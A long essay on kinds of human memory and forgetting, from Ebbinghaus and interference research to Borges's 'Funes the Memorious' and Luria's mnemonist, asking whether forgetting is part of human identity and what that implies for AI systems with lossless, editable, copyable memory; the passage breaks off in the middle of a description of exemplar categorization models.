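# Perfect recall, forgetting and the differences between human and machine memory

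## Kinds of memory, kinds of forgetting and the argument at issue

Memory is the capacity to keep what one has learned or lived through and to draw on it later. A number of philosophers and psychologists argue that forgetting, which most people regard as a failure of this capacity, serves functions a mind needs. Some of them also hold that it is part of what makes a human being the person he or she is. This idea has become relevant to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude, because many of them now come with records of past conversations. A computer can store such a record exactly, an operator can alter it, and a copy is as good as the original. If forgetting is part of human identity, an AI system with this kind of memory might resemble a human being less the more it remembers.

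The answer depends a good deal on what "memory", "forgetting" and "identity" mean. Each word covers several things, and it is easy to establish a claim about one of them and then mistakenly apply it to another.

### Kinds of memory

In *Why AI must learn to forget*, the philosopher Ali Boyle describes introducing herself to another philosopher, only to learn that they had already met at a conference and talked at length over dinner. Even after hearing this, she struggled to remember the evening.

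If Boyle had remembered the dinner, with the table, the talk and the sense of having been there, that would have been an episodic memory, a memory of a particular event that one has experienced. Semantic memory is memory of facts, without recall of learning them. One such fact is that conferences often include dinners. A less obvious example is the fact that Boyle once dined with this colleague, if Boyle knows it only from hearsay. In a parallel case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017), someone who visited the CN Tower in Toronto as a child, but knows this only because their parents told them later, remembers the visit semantically. The two kinds of memory therefore cannot differ only in their subject matter. The psychologist Endel Tulving, whose terms these are, at first defined episodic memory by its content, as information about what happened, where and when.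 He later emphasized what remembering is like for the person who does it. A dated transcript of a conversation would meet the earlier definition fairly easily, but it is not obvious that it would meet the later one.

Autobiographical memory is memory of the events and facts of one's own life. It covers whole periods and the general course of a life as well as single evenings, so Boyle can forget the dinner and still remember the career in which it took place.

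Psychologists also divide remembering into stages. Noba's *Memory (Encoding, Storage, Retrieval)*, a textbook chapter, defines encoding as the initial learning of information, storage as maintaining it over time, and retrieval as accessing it when needed. Boyle had to take in the colleague's face and name at dinner, keep them afterwards, and then recall the name on seeing the face. A failure at any stage would produce the same embarrassment. Boyle may have attended to the argument and hardly noticed the face. The memory trace, the state that an experience leaves behind and that later helps a person remember it, may have faded. Or the trace may have been intact, but the face, seen out of its original setting, failed to bring back the name. The stages also affect one another, since the way a person encodes something determines which cues will work later. People reconstruct the past from their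 traces together with what they now believe, so a trace is not a recording.

### Three things people call forgetting

If Boyle never took in the face, "forgot" is the wrong word. *Forgetting* (Frise, 2018) makes explicit that people cannot forget what they never learned. When someone did learn something, "forgot" can mean erasure, inaccessibility or disregard.

Erasure is forgetting in which the stored information no longer exists. If nothing of the dinner survived in Boyle's brain, a photograph of the table could teach Boyle about the evening afresh but could not revive the memory. Inaccessibility is forgetting in which the information is still stored but the person cannot bring it to mind at the moment. In this case, the photograph might revive the memory. Disregard is leaving available information out of thought or decision. If the colleague had been rude at dinner, Boyle might remember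 this perfectly well but resolve to let it play no part in their dealings. People call that forgetting ("let's forget it"), though only in an extended sense.

Tulving and Pearlstone's *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words* (1966) provides the classic evidence that failing to recall something need not mean it has been erased. In the study, 929 high-school students from around Toronto heard lists of 12, 24 or 48 words, with a category name before each word or small group of words, such as "weapons" before "bomb, cannon". Half the students then wrote down the words they could remember without any cues, while the others were given the category names. On the 48-word list with one word per category, the names raised recall by almost 20 words, or 126 per cent. All the students had heard the same lists under the same conditions, so the difference had to arise at retrieval,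 and many of the words that the uncued students failed to recall must still have been in storage. Guessing from the category could not explain the difference. On one 24-word list where the names helped only a little, Tulving and Pearlstone estimated that lucky guesses would add about a sixth of a word to the average score, but the actual gain was more than ten times that.

Erasure is much harder to demonstrate. In his contribution to Davis, Loftus and colleagues' *Forgetting* (2007), Michael Davis wrote that proof would require showing that every cellular and molecular change involved in forming the memory had reversed, since any remaining change might support recall under a clever enough test. He wrote that nobody could make such measurements on any organism, and he doubted that anyone ever would on a complex one. He made an exception for dementia that kills the cells themselves. Healthy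 brains may still erase some memories, and Davis thought it would be useful for a brain not to keep everything. But a theory that erasure in particular makes people who they are would rest on a process that observers can hardly ever confirm.

Disregard has the weakest claim to being called forgetting. On Frise's analysis, people forget something only if they have learned it, are failing to access it from within, and either intend to access it or find it inaccessible. Frise reserves "inaccessible" for blockages firmer than a one-off lapse, but for questions about identity the word can cover both. In the case of the rude colleague, Boyle could recall the rudeness at any time and has no wish to, so Boyle has not forgotten it. *The Importance of Forgetting* (Basu 2022), which is concerned with what people owe one another, counts more things as forgetting. It distinguishes "no-trace" forgetting,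 "archival" forgetting, in which a memory becomes hard to access, and "siloing", in which people isolate a memory so that it plays no role in their inferences. These correspond closely, if not exactly, to erasure, inaccessibility and disregard.

The distinctions matter because a statement about forgetting can be true in one sense and false in another. The claim that forgetting destroys knowledge is true of erasure but false of many cases of inaccessibility. Frise's example is a quiz player who knows that James Monroe was the fifth American president but for the moment cannot produce the name. The claim that people can forget at will is plausible for disregard and much less so for erasure or inaccessibility. The moral benefits of forgetting also depend on which kind is meant. A person who wants to outgrow an old mistake may need only that others stop bringing it up, and disregard is enough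 for that. But if the worry is that someone might bring it up again in ten years, only erasure would prevent it.

### Where an AI system holds information

Parametric memory is what a model retains in its weights, the numbers set during training. Anthropic's lesson *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* explains that a model's ability to recite facts from its weights emerged as a side effect of learning to predict text.

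The context window is the text a model can process at once, which Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* compares to working memory. It has a fixed maximum size, and when a long conversation approaches that limit, an application may replace the full text with a summary.

An external store is a set of files or databases outside the model. Software copies records from it into the context window. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for instance, lets Claude create, read, update and delete files that persist between sessions.

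Engineers often borrow the words "episodic" and "semantic" for such systems. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also uses them, but warns against taking the shared vocabulary as evidence that machine memory is equivalent to human memory.

### Two questions about identity

"Who am I?" and "Will I still exist tomorrow?" are both questions about personal identity, but they have little in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* describes the first as a question of characterization, which concerns the properties a person takes to define him or her. The second is about persistence, or numerical identity over time, which concerns whether a being at one time and a being at another are one thing or two. The entry gives the hypothetical example of a woman named Baffles who loses much of her memory or changes dramatically in character.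 Friends might say that she is no longer the same person, but this presupposes that Baffles still exists and has changed.

Schechtman (2024), in *Personal identity and mental time travel*, asks which kind of identity people mean when they say that memories make us who we are. She also raises the possibility that past experiences make us who we are and memories merely inform us of them. In her view, the sense of self that people get from remembering their past and imagining their future contributes to their identity over time but does not fully account for it.

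The word "constitutive" needs the same care. A feature is constitutive of a thing if it is part of what makes it the thing it is, rather than something that only causes or helps it. The rule that bishops move diagonally is constitutive of chess. Good lighting is useful for chess, and may even be indispensable to players who cannot see in the dark, but it is not part of the game. One way to tell the two apart is to ask what would happen if something else did the same job. People can play chess by daylight instead of lamplight, but if they replaced the rule for bishops, they would be playing a different game.

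Much writing on forgetting does not distinguish between the claim that forgetting is beneficial and the claim that it is constitutive, meaning that it is part of what makes something what it is. The anthropologist Paul Connerton lists a type of forgetting "that is constitutive in the formation of a new identity". In Kastner, Najafi and Connerton's *Historical Amnesias* (2011), he explains that people who have changed their politics, for example, would do badly to dwell on their former attachments, because the memories would clash with their present lives and serve no practical purpose. This gives a benefit of forgetting but leaves open whether a convert who remembered everything, and bore the discomfort, would have any less of a new identity. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, likewise write that forgetting "plays a constitutive role in enabling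 relationships to evolve", but they go on to describe how it makes forgiveness easier and helps people move past their embarrassments.

Conversely, a memory can matter to identity without being useful. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) gives the example of a household robot whose shared history with its owner doesn't make it more efficient at chores. If that history is reduced to a note that the user likes to be comforted, the robot may work as well as before, but the owner loses part of what made it recognisable as this particular robot.

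### The argument

With these terms in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. Forgetting partly constitutes human identity.
2. Machine memory is lossless, editable by third parties and copyable. (Storage is lossless if one can recover the original from it exactly.)
3. So, as its memory grows, an AI system persists in a less humanlike way.

People who defend something like the opening premise usually have characterization in mind. *Remembering me* (2016), whose subtitle refers to "the psychological necessity of forgetting", ties a strong sense of identity to a personal narrative that fits both the person's present self and their autobiographical memory. The premise is much stranger as a claim about persistence. If memory makes someone the same person over time, as a tradition going back to John Locke holds, then forgetting seems to threaten identity rather than contribute to it. The argument's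 conclusion, however, is about how an AI system persists. To reach it from a premise about characterization, a defender has to say that a human way of persisting includes how a person's sense of self changes over the years, and that forgetting is part of that change.

People who forget very little and yet have an ordinary sense of who they are would count heavily against the premise, understood this way. People with highly superior autobiographical memory (HSAM), who can recall events from most days of their lives, are therefore an important test. The premise would also be weakened if every benefit its defenders cite could be had without forgetting, for example by disregarding some of what is remembered.

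The premise about machines combines three properties that need separate evidence and hold to different degrees depending on where the memory is stored. External stores fit the description best. Anthropic gives developers complete control over where its memory tool's files are kept, and Han and colleagues find that external stores offer the strongest support for deleting records and tracing where they came from. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) uses the example of a user's birthday, which is hard to locate in a model's weights, and gives the difficulty of auditing, deleting and updating such knowledge as the reason most deployed agents rely on stores that people can inspect. Losslessness is also doubtful, because a summary that replaces a conversation may drop details, and Boyle thinks infallible memory is infeasible for any finite system. It is also in some tension with editability,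 since once a third party has edited a record, the original is recoverable only if somebody kept the earlier version.

A less technical objection is that an external record may not be the system's own memory. Frise describes a person who watches footage of what he was doing a year ago and still cannot recall it. He is forgetting it even as he watches, because he has access to it only through the footage. If an AI system's external store is like this footage, the store can be perfect even though the system forgets a great deal.

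Even if both premises are true, the conclusion needs further support. Only losslessness concerns forgetting, so editing and copying must bear on the conclusion in some other way, presumably through a further premise that other people cannot rewrite or duplicate a human being's memories in the same way. This matters to engineers because, as *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) observes, the old philosophical questions about identity become practical when agents persist, migrate and replicate. The phrase "as its memory grows" also needs support, since a file with ten entries can be just as lossless as one with ten million. Growth increases the amount that the machine has kept and a human being in the same position would have forgotten, so the argument must show that this amount, and not just the kind of storage, makes the difference. That step would fail if a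 system with an enormous store left most of it unused and its conduct changed over time much as a person's does.

Being less humanlike also doesn't make something less of a persisting individual. Dogs and rocks persist too, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and we can ask what it takes for them to do so. A rock persists in a very different way from a human being, but it is still the same rock centuries later. An AI system that never forgot might be a very odd individual by human standards and still be easier to re-identify from one year to the next than any of the people who talk to it.

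## How human forgetting works and what it is for

People come to forget through several different mechanisms, and not all of these are equally plausible parts of who someone is.

### The forgetting curve

Hermann Ebbinghaus, a German psychologist, ran the first rigorous experiments on forgetting in 1879 and 1880, with himself as the only subject. He memorized rows of thirteen nonsense syllables, waited between about 20 minutes and 31 days, and then relearned them. He measured savings, the share of the original effort that he did not need the second time. *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve* (Murre and Dros, 2015) gives the example of a list that takes 25 repetitions to learn and 20 to relearn a day later, a saving of 5 in 25, or 20 per cent.

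Ebbinghaus lost a great deal at first and then less and less. Anderson and Schooler (1991), in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, fit his results with the formula

P = 47.56 × T^(−0.126)

where P is the percentage saved and T is the delay in hours. This gives savings of about 48 per cent after an hour, 32 per cent after a day and 21 per cent after 31 days. The formula is a power function. Many people expect forgetting to be exponential instead, like radioactive decay, with the same fraction of what is left disappearing every hour. But an exponential curve through the first two of those values would leave practically nothing after 31 days.

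Dros, then aged 22, spent 70 hours learning and relearning such lists, with results similar to Ebbinghaus's. Murre and Dros also concluded that the curve is probably not quite smooth, but jumps upwards at 24 hours, which some researchers attribute to sleep. If so, forgetting depends on what happens during the delay as well as its length.

Ebbinghaus's forgetting curve shows how performance changes with time, but it doesn't show that memory traces decay, because the longer he waited, the more other syllables he had learned in between. The savings method can show that a memory has not been completely erased, since someone who cannot recite any of a row of syllables but relearns it faster than a new row must have kept something. Zero savings, however, would not prove that nothing was left.

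### Interference

Interference theory explains forgetting as competition between memories. As *On the reliability of retrieval-induced forgetting* describes it, when several memories are associated with the same cue, some can prevent a person from retrieving another, even if that memory's trace has not weakened.

Gershman, Fiete and Irie argue in *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) that human memory is limited mainly by retrieval rather than storage. They cite experiments in which Shiffrin gave people a series of word lists and asked them to recall the list before the latest one. The length of the latest list made no difference, although a longer one should have done more damage if new words pushed old ones out of storage. Recall depended instead on the length of the list people were trying to remember, which suggests that its own words were competing with one another. In another study,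 people learned to associate words with locations. As time passed, they more often failed to recall a location at all, but the locations they did recall were as precise as before.

Gershman and colleagues say there is no decisive evidence that stored information is ever permanently lost. This supports their view less than it seems to, because if Michael Davis is right that proving erasure would take measurements nobody can make, we would lack decisive evidence even if brains erased information every night.

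A recent mouse experiment suggests that interference can also change the memory trace itself. In *Contamination of Engram Coactivity Networks During Forgetting*, An, Yang and Wang (2026) taught mice the locations of objects and then let them explore somewhere new. Exploring made the mice forget the locations only if it happened within a limited period after learning, while the memory was still consolidating. In the mice that forgot, the new experience had disrupted the core of the network of cells holding the memory, and they later retrieved a reorganized version of it. This could be described as partial erasure or as a failure to finish forming the memory.

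### Forgetting caused by remembering

Retrieving one memory can make related ones harder to recall, an effect called retrieval-induced forgetting. *Does retrieving a memory insulate it against memory inhibition?* describes a typical experiment. People study pairs such as FOOD–BREAD, FOOD–CHERRY and DRINKS–SCOTCH, then practise retrieving "bread" from the cue FOOD–B. They do not practise "cherry" or anything from the drinks category. On the final test they do well on "bread", but they recall "cherry" less often than "scotch".

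There are two main explanations for why recalling one memory can make a related one harder to recall. *Competitive Semantic Memory Retrieval* uses the example of a friend who has moved house. On the blocking account, recalling her new address strengthens its link to the question "where does she live?", so it comes to mind first and blocks the old one. On the inhibition account, the brain suppresses the memory of the old address itself. One way to decide between them is to test the memory with a different cue. If "bread" only blocks "cherry", a cue unrelated to bread should bring "cherry" back as easily as ever. In *A retrieval-specific mechanism of adaptive forgetting in the mammalian brain*, rats forgot competing objects whatever the cue, which favours inhibition. According to Nair and Reddy (2026) in *Tracing memory suppression and transformation*, the question is still open for humans.

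Neither explanation requires erasure. It is unclear how long the effect lasts. Storm, Bjork and Bjork (2012) write that competing items become less recallable "at least for a while". In the rats, the effect seemed undiminished after 24 hours. In *The roles of delay and retroactive interference in retrieval-induced forgetting*, words like "scotch" faded with time while words like "cherry" hardly did, so the gap between them could close without anyone recovering a lost word.

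The effect extends beyond word lists. Nair and Reddy report that witnesses who practise recalling some details of a crime become worse at recalling others, and that people who discuss their shared past tend to find it harder to recall what they leave unsaid.

### Trying to forget

People can also try to forget something. In the think/no-think experiment, participants learn several dozen word pairs. The experimenter then shows them the first word of most pairs and tells them either to recall its partner or to keep the partner out of mind. On a surprise test afterwards, they remember fewer of the words they suppressed than of the words left out of this phase. *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* (Niczyporuk, 2025) cites two meta-analyses that found a small to moderate effect in healthy people. The effect persists even when experimenters pay for each correct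 answer, so participants are probably not just withholding words they remember. But several studies failed to find it, and it was not statistically significant in clinical and subclinical groups taken together, so the people with most reason to forget something may be the least able to do so.

Researchers also use new cues here to test whether the memory itself has suffered. Someone who has suppressed "roach" might see "insect – r". Recall is usually lower on this test as well, although the result is less robust. So a person who refuses to think about something may become somewhat less able to recall it, rather than just disregarding it. The memory becomes less accessible, but these experiments don't show that it is ever erased. It is also uncertain whether active suppression is the best explanation for the results. *Mechanisms of Forgetting*, a systematic review from August 2026, found no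 study that directly compared it with decay, interference or simple retrieval failure.

### Biological weakening

The processes most likely to erase memories are those that undo the physical effects of learning. When an animal learns, some connections between its neurons grow stronger, partly because the receiving cells add receptors. The cells can later remove these receptors. *The Persistence and Transience of Memory* (Richards and Frankland, 2017) describes rats that got a mild shock on entering a dark compartment. They avoided it an hour later but had forgotten by the next day. Rats given a peptide that blocks receptor removal still remembered then. New neurons can also cause forgetting, because they remodel the circuits they join. Giving mice a running wheel doubled the rate at which they grew new neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for episodic memory, and weakened a fear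 they had learned earlier.

Even these memories may survive. *Memory processing by hippocampal adult-born neurons*, a 2025 review, reports that by using light to reactivate the cells involved in the original learning, researchers have recovered memories that mice lost in infancy. In another experiment, researchers taught animals to fear the stimulation of a nerve pathway and then weakened the pathway until the fear disappeared. When they strengthened the pathway again, the fear came back. This result is harder to interpret, because either part of the memory had survived or the researchers had recreated it.

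Gershman and colleagues demonstrate something similar in a small artificial neural network. The network first learned to tell apart two handwritten digits. After it learned to tell apart two kinds of clothing, its accuracy on the digits fell from about 99 per cent to about 9 per cent. They restored its performance without retraining it by amplifying the weight changes from the digit training, and they conclude that the memory had been there all along. But the final weights contain only the sum of the changes from both tasks, so amplifying one set requires a separate record of it. Whether the network had forgotten the digits or only lost access to them depends on whether that record counts as part of its memory.

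### The odds of needing a memory

Anderson and Schooler offer an explanation for why evolution would produce a memory that loses so much. They start from the fact that searching any large collection takes effort. They assume that memories come up for consideration in order of need probability, p, which is the probability that a person needs a given memory now. If C is the cost of considering a memory and G is the gain from a successful retrieval, the search should stop once C is greater than pG.

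To see how need changes with time, they examined two years of *New York Times* headlines, recordings of parents talking to children, and the emails that Anderson received between 1985 and 1989. Every message gave Anderson a reason to remember who the sender was. In all three sources, the odds that an item would be needed fell as a power of the time since it last appeared. For the emails, using natural logarithms, the result was

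log odds = −1.09 − 0.83 × log days

where the odds are p/(1 − p). If someone wrote yesterday, the number of days is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the odds of another message today are e^(−1.09), or 0.34. That is a probability of about 25 per cent. After ten days of silence the probability is 4.7 per cent, and after 100 days it is 0.7 per cent. Now suppose, purely for illustration, that recalling the right sender is worth 50 times the cost of considering one. Then it makes sense to consider a sender only while p is at least 2 per cent, which is to say for about 29 days.

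Memory and the environment match in the shape of their curves but not in the exponent, which was 0.126 for Ebbinghaus's syllables and 0.83 for the emails. The theory allows the exponents to differ, which makes it easier to confirm. The spacing effect is a more demanding test. People who study something twice do better on a distant exam if the two sessions were far apart. The headlines showed the same pattern. Among words that had appeared exactly twice in 100 days, and not recently, those with widely spaced appearances were more likely to appear again. Anderson and Schooler believe that memory has its structure because the environment does, though they admit that one could still attribute the match to accident.

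If this account is right, it explains why some memories should be harder to reach than others, but it doesn't imply that any should be destroyed. A sender who has dropped below the threshold becomes worth remembering again as soon as another message arrives.

### Flexibility and overfitting

Richards and Frankland offer a different argument, that the purpose of memory is to help us make good decisions and that forgetting directly contributes to this. They doubt that brains forget to save space, since by one estimate a tenth of the neurons in a human brain could store about a billion separate memories.

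One claimed benefit of forgetting is flexibility. Mice learned to find a platform hidden in a pool of water, and researchers then moved the platform to the opposite side. Mice that had grown extra neurons in the meantime, and so had forgotten more, found the new position more efficiently. In a similar task with smells, forgetting helped only when the new lesson contradicted the old one, so the mice were not better learners in general. The best rate of forgetting depends on how fast things change. In a model of decision-making in flies, faster forgetting earned more reward when the consequences of an action changed often, and slower forgetting earned more when they seldom changed.

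The other benefit is that forgetting prevents overfitting. A statistician can draw a simple line through a scatter of points, or a curve with so many adjustable parameters that it passes through every one. The curve fits the old data better but predicts new data worse, because much of what it fits is noise. In the same way, Richards and Frankland suggest, a person who remembers that soccer balls are generally made of pentagons and hexagons is better prepared for the next ball than one who has stored the exact pattern of every ball so far. Borges's fictional Funes, who forgets nothing and struggles to think in general terms, is like the second person. Engineers prevent overfitting in neural networks by methods such as weight decay, which keeps shrinking the connections between units. Richards and Frankland liken this to the weakening of synapses.

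The animal evidence for this second benefit, generalization, is less clear. A rat that has learned to fear one place will freeze only there the next day, but after a week or more it will also freeze in a different place. Blocking the removal of receptors prevents this, so Richards and Frankland interpret it as forgetting that helps the animal generalize. But Gershman and colleagues point out that the rat can tell the two places apart again after a brief return to the original one, so the details were still stored. Generalizing may therefore require only that details be temporarily hard to retrieve. It is also debatable whether a rat that has come to fear a harmless cage has learned anything useful.

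### A condition of remembering

An older, stronger version of the argument holds that memory could not work at all without forgetting. William James, quoting the French psychologist Théodule-Armand Ribot, wrote that "one condition of remembering is that we should forget", in a passage that Wealden Wordsmith's *Jorge Luis Borges* reproduces.

Ribot says that we must forget a prodigious number of things totally and a large number only momentarily. These two claims need separate arguments. Recalling an afternoon in every detail would take an afternoon, so useful recall has to leave details out. This supports the need for momentary forgetting. A person recalling a conversation must leave out the wallpaper, but may have no trouble describing it when someone asks. Total forgetting would be necessary only if people had no other way to keep the wallpaper out of their thoughts.

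### From useful to constitutive

Even if forgetting has all the benefits its defenders claim, that wouldn't make it essential to memory, since something else might provide the same benefits. A mouse that remembered both the old and current positions of the platform, and knew which was which, would swim to the right place without having forgotten anything. Richards and Frankland themselves note that brains can tie memories to particular contexts, so that each tends to be recalled only where it applies.

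Much of the biological evidence comes from flies, worms and rodents. If forgetting also makes fruit flies more flexible, the flexibility it gives people can hardly explain what is distinctive about a human self.

A defender might answer that people, unlike flies, have life stories, and that forgetting shapes them. Nair and Reddy describe an influential account on which a person's current sense of self and life story limit which memories are available, so that remembering serves the continuity of identity as much as accuracy. Retrieval-induced forgetting would fit this account, since retelling some episodes would make the omitted ones harder to recall. I think this is a much better argument for the premise than usefulness. But a life story only needs some memories to be more prominent than others, which doesn't require losing the rest. *Altered brain activity during active forgetting in highly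 superior autobiographical memory* notes that people with HSAM recall countless details of little or no relevance to their lives, and nothing in the adaptive argument implies that they have no life story.

Some forgetting is simply failure, and Ribot allowed that in certain cases it is a malady. Failing to place the name of an old friend who writes after two years can be called an occasional bad result of a policy that works well on average, but amnesia after a head injury cannot. A theory that made forgetting as such part of what constitutes identity would have to count the injury as contributing to who the patient is, or explain which kinds of forgetting qualify and why.

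### Cheap storage and good search

The adaptive argument gives a machine with cheap storage and good search no reason to forget as much as people do. Under Anderson and Schooler's rule, when a search should stop depends on how much effort it takes to consider one more item. If that effort fell to a tenth in the email example, a sender would be worth considering until p dropped to 0.2 per cent, which would take about 480 days instead of 29, assuming that the curve continues beyond the 100 days the data cover. The rule gave no reason to delete anything even when storage was expensive.

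Interference is a more serious problem because it comes from similarity, not lack of space. Gershman and colleagues compare memory to a book with an index, where the index helps the reader find a subject and the text contains the information. A store with a thousand nearly identical records of one user's requests is like a book whose index lists a thousand pages under the same heading. A good search has to pick out the right record and recognize when an address is out of date.

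Richards and Frankland's argument applies more fully to machines because it never depended on a shortage of space. A system that gave every old record full weight would act on outdated information and mistake flukes for patterns. The remedy is to reduce the influence of such records, which decay rules in agent software can do by ranking them lower without deleting them. Deletion would also guarantee that they never come back, which is not always an advantage. If the experimenter moved the platform back to its first position, a mouse whose old memory had been erased would have to learn that position again.

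## Borges's Funes and whether abstraction requires forgetting

Jorge Luis Borges's story "Funes the Memorious", published in the Argentine newspaper *La Nación* on 7 June 1942, is the best-known picture of a mind that cannot think because it cannot forget. The neuroscientist Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, in *"Funes the Memorious" and Other Cases of Extraordinary Memory*, traces the story to Borges's insomnia. Lying awake, Borges tried and failed to forget his body, the furniture and the streets outside, and then imagined a man who could forget nothing.

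### The story

Ireneo Funes lives with his mother in the Uruguayan town of Fray Bentos, where people know him for telling the time without a clock. A half-tamed horse throws him, and the fall leaves him paralysed. When he regains consciousness, he perceives and remembers everything, including the years before the accident. The narrator, who has an ordinary memory, places their first meeting in March or February of 1884. In the translation in The Paris Review (1962), Funes later writes to him and gives the date as 7 February.

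Funes gives every number its own name, so that 7,013 is "Máximo Pérez" and 7,014 is "the railroad", and within a few days he has passed 24,000. The narrator objects that such names leave out what 365 means, which is three hundreds, six tens and five ones. Funes doesn't understand, or doesn't want to. He also considered a language with a separate word for each stone, bird and branch, but rejected it as too general, because he remembers how each leaf looked every time he saw it. It bothers him that a dog seen from the side at 3:14 should have the same name as the dog seen from the front at 3:15. The narrator suspects that Funes was not very capable of thought, since "to think is to forget differences, generalize, make abstractions".

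Funes's number system is the clearest example of what is wrong with him, and the problem isn't the size of his memory. Someone who uses ordinary numerals can add any two numbers by knowing the sum of each pair of digits and a rule for carrying. Funes gives each number an unrelated name, so he would need a separate fact for each pair of numbers. For 24,000 numbers, that is 576 million facts, or about half that if he notices that order doesn't matter. A perfect memory could hold them all, but they wouldn't help him add a number he hadn't yet named. Ordinary numerals would, and he could adopt them without forgetting any of his names.

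### Funes as a nominalist

Stewart (1996), in *Borges’ Refutation of Nominalism in “Funes el memorioso”*, reads the story as an argument against nominalism, the view that only particular things exist. For a nominalist, individual dogs exist, but they don't share a further thing called doghood, and "dog" is merely a name that people apply to many animals. On Stewart's reading, Borges imagines a man who lives in the world exactly as nominalists describe it, and shows that he could not think.

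The idea of a language with a separate name for every particular thing comes from John Locke, who gave three reasons against it. Nobody could remember so many names. Speakers would not understand one another's names for things that only one of them had seen. And such a language would do little for knowledge, which starts from particular things but consists largely of general statements about them. Borges gives Funes a perfect memory, which removes the first problem and lets the story concentrate on the third. Stewart adds that once someone insists on particulars, it is hard to know where to stop. If one word for all dogs is too coarse, then so is one name for a single dog, which looks different from each side and at each moment. Eventually no individual dog is left, only a mass of separate perceptions.

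This is a good objection to the idea of a mind without general concepts, but it is less clear that it refutes nominalism. Nominalists deny that general concepts correspond to anything outside the mind, but, as Stewart himself explains, they accept that people form such concepts by abstracting from many perceptions. A nominalist can therefore agree that Funes is unable to think, and say that this is because he doesn't abstract from particulars as everyone else does.

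Borges's portrait of Funes is also inconsistent. Funes learns Latin from a dictionary and a volume of Pliny, but as Stewart points out, knowing all the endings of the dative case is no use to someone who can't grasp the rule for when to use it. And when Funes complains that a dog seen at two different moments has the same name, he must already have recognized it as the same dog.

### Storing details and ignoring them

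The narrator's remark about thinking conflates two claims. One is that a mind which stores every detail cannot form abstractions. Simone Redaelli defends a similar claim in the online magazine Merion West, arguing that people are intelligent because they remember so little. The other is that abstraction consists of ignoring details. Someone with a complete memory could still do that, for example by thinking about a remembered conversation without thinking about the wallpaper. Thought would require details to be erased or inaccessible only if storing them was itself what prevented abstraction.

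Borges's Spanish verb, *olvidar*, means to forget. The English translation that Blackman quotes in an online essay on the story has "to ignore (or forget) differences". The claim that abstraction requires ignoring differences is easier to defend, but it makes Funes's perfect memory irrelevant, because his problem would then be that he can't ignore anything.

### Luria's mnemonist

Solomon Shereshevsky, a Moscow newspaper reporter whose case is famous in psychology, resembled Funes. His editor noticed that he never took notes and suggested that he have his memory tested. The psychologist Alexander Luria studied him for some thirty years and, as Quian Quiroga recounts, could not find a limit to what he remembered. Luria's book about him, *The Mind of a Mnemonist*, appeared in 1968, long after Borges's story. Mecacci (2013), in *Solomon V. Shereshevsky*, finds no sign that either writer influenced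 the other.

Shereshevsky had strong synaesthesia, an involuntary link between the senses, so a voice could have a colour and a texture for him. These associations and some simple mnemonic techniques allowed him to recall long strings of digits many years after hearing them. Luria also called him "quite inept at logical organization", which makes him look like evidence that an enormous memory is bad for thinking.

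Later accounts make Shereshevsky seem less like Funes. *The Mystery of Solomon Shereshevsky*, an online post, quotes a journalist who spoke to his nephew. According to the nephew, Shereshevsky could be forgetful, didn't always recall things he hadn't tried to memorize, and trained for hours a day for his stage performances. Basic dates are also uncertain. Mecacci dates Shereshevsky's meeting with Luria to July 1926, when Shereshevsky was just under thirty. Shereshevsky himself dated it to 13 April 1929 and gave his age as thirty-seven, so either he or his biographers were wrong. Luria's file on him survives at Luria's country house, and Mecacci hoped that someone would study it.

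Some of Shereshevsky's difficulties also seem to have arisen while he was listening, before he had to remember anything. In 1951 he noted that he had become so interested in the film director Sergei Eisenstein's voice, which to him was like a flame with fibres sticking out of it, that he couldn't follow what Eisenstein was saying. Shereshevsky was one man with both intense synaesthesia and a highly trained memory, so his case cannot show which of these, if either, made him bad at logical organization. People with HSAM are a better test, since there are more of them and their memories don't depend on stage training.

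### Neurons that respond to concepts

Quian Quiroga's interest in Funes is partly biological. Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in the brains of patients with severe epilepsy to locate the source of their seizures, which also lets researchers record from single neurons. Some neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus, respond to a particular person or place in many different forms. One such "concept cell" may respond to various photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to her written or spoken name. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (2014) explains that the response stays the same while the sensory details vary, whereas Funes has all the details but can't grasp the concept. According to MIT Learn's *Borges and Memory*, a description of Quian Quiroga's book, this contrast prompted him to investigate where Borges got the idea.

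In Hospital del Mar Research Institute's *The way we remember is the basis of human intelligence* (2026), he goes further, saying that other animals lack this way of forming memories, that it gives rise to human intelligence, and that "we forget in order to remember because we understand what happens to us". If he is right, that would answer the objection that flies and mice forget too, and so support the premise that forgetting is part of human identity. However, storing the meaning of a scene instead of a picture of it is a matter of encoding, and a person who never took in a detail such as the wallpaper hasn't forgotten it.

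Concept cells are also not evidence that the brain has lost the details. In *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) describe the cells as providing a coarse scaffold for a memory, with pointers to other parts of the cortex where the brain stores the sights and sounds. A brain organized this way keeps both the concept and the details but stores them in different places.

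Some researchers suggest that the cells respond to visual features that several faces share, rather than to concepts. Arruda and Quian Quiroga reply that the study behind this suggestion used only one trial per picture, and that its recorded responses came about 438 milliseconds after the picture appeared, too late to reflect visual perception. They also describe a cell that responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who both acted in *Rocky* films, but not to Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky. They think the patient had learned an association between the two men. If so, the cell responds to something that depends on that patient's experiences, not to a particular picture or a tidy category.

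### Categories made of remembered cases

Psychologists have worked out in some detail how a mind could keep every case and still generalize. According to exemplar models, people learn a category such as "dog" by storing memories of individual dogs. To classify a new animal, they compare it with all the dogs and cats they have stored and choose the category it resembles more. These models fit nominalism rather well, since they work without a stored idea of a dog in general.

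A well-established version is Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model, which *Prototype or Exemplar Representations in the 5/5 Category Learning Task* sets out. In its simplest form, the similarity between a new item and a stored one is

similarity = exp(−c × distance)

where c is a sensitivity parameter that determines how quickly similarity falls as distance grows. The model adds up the new item's similarities to all the cases in each category. The probability of choosing category A is then

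P(A) = sum for A / (sum for A + sum for B)

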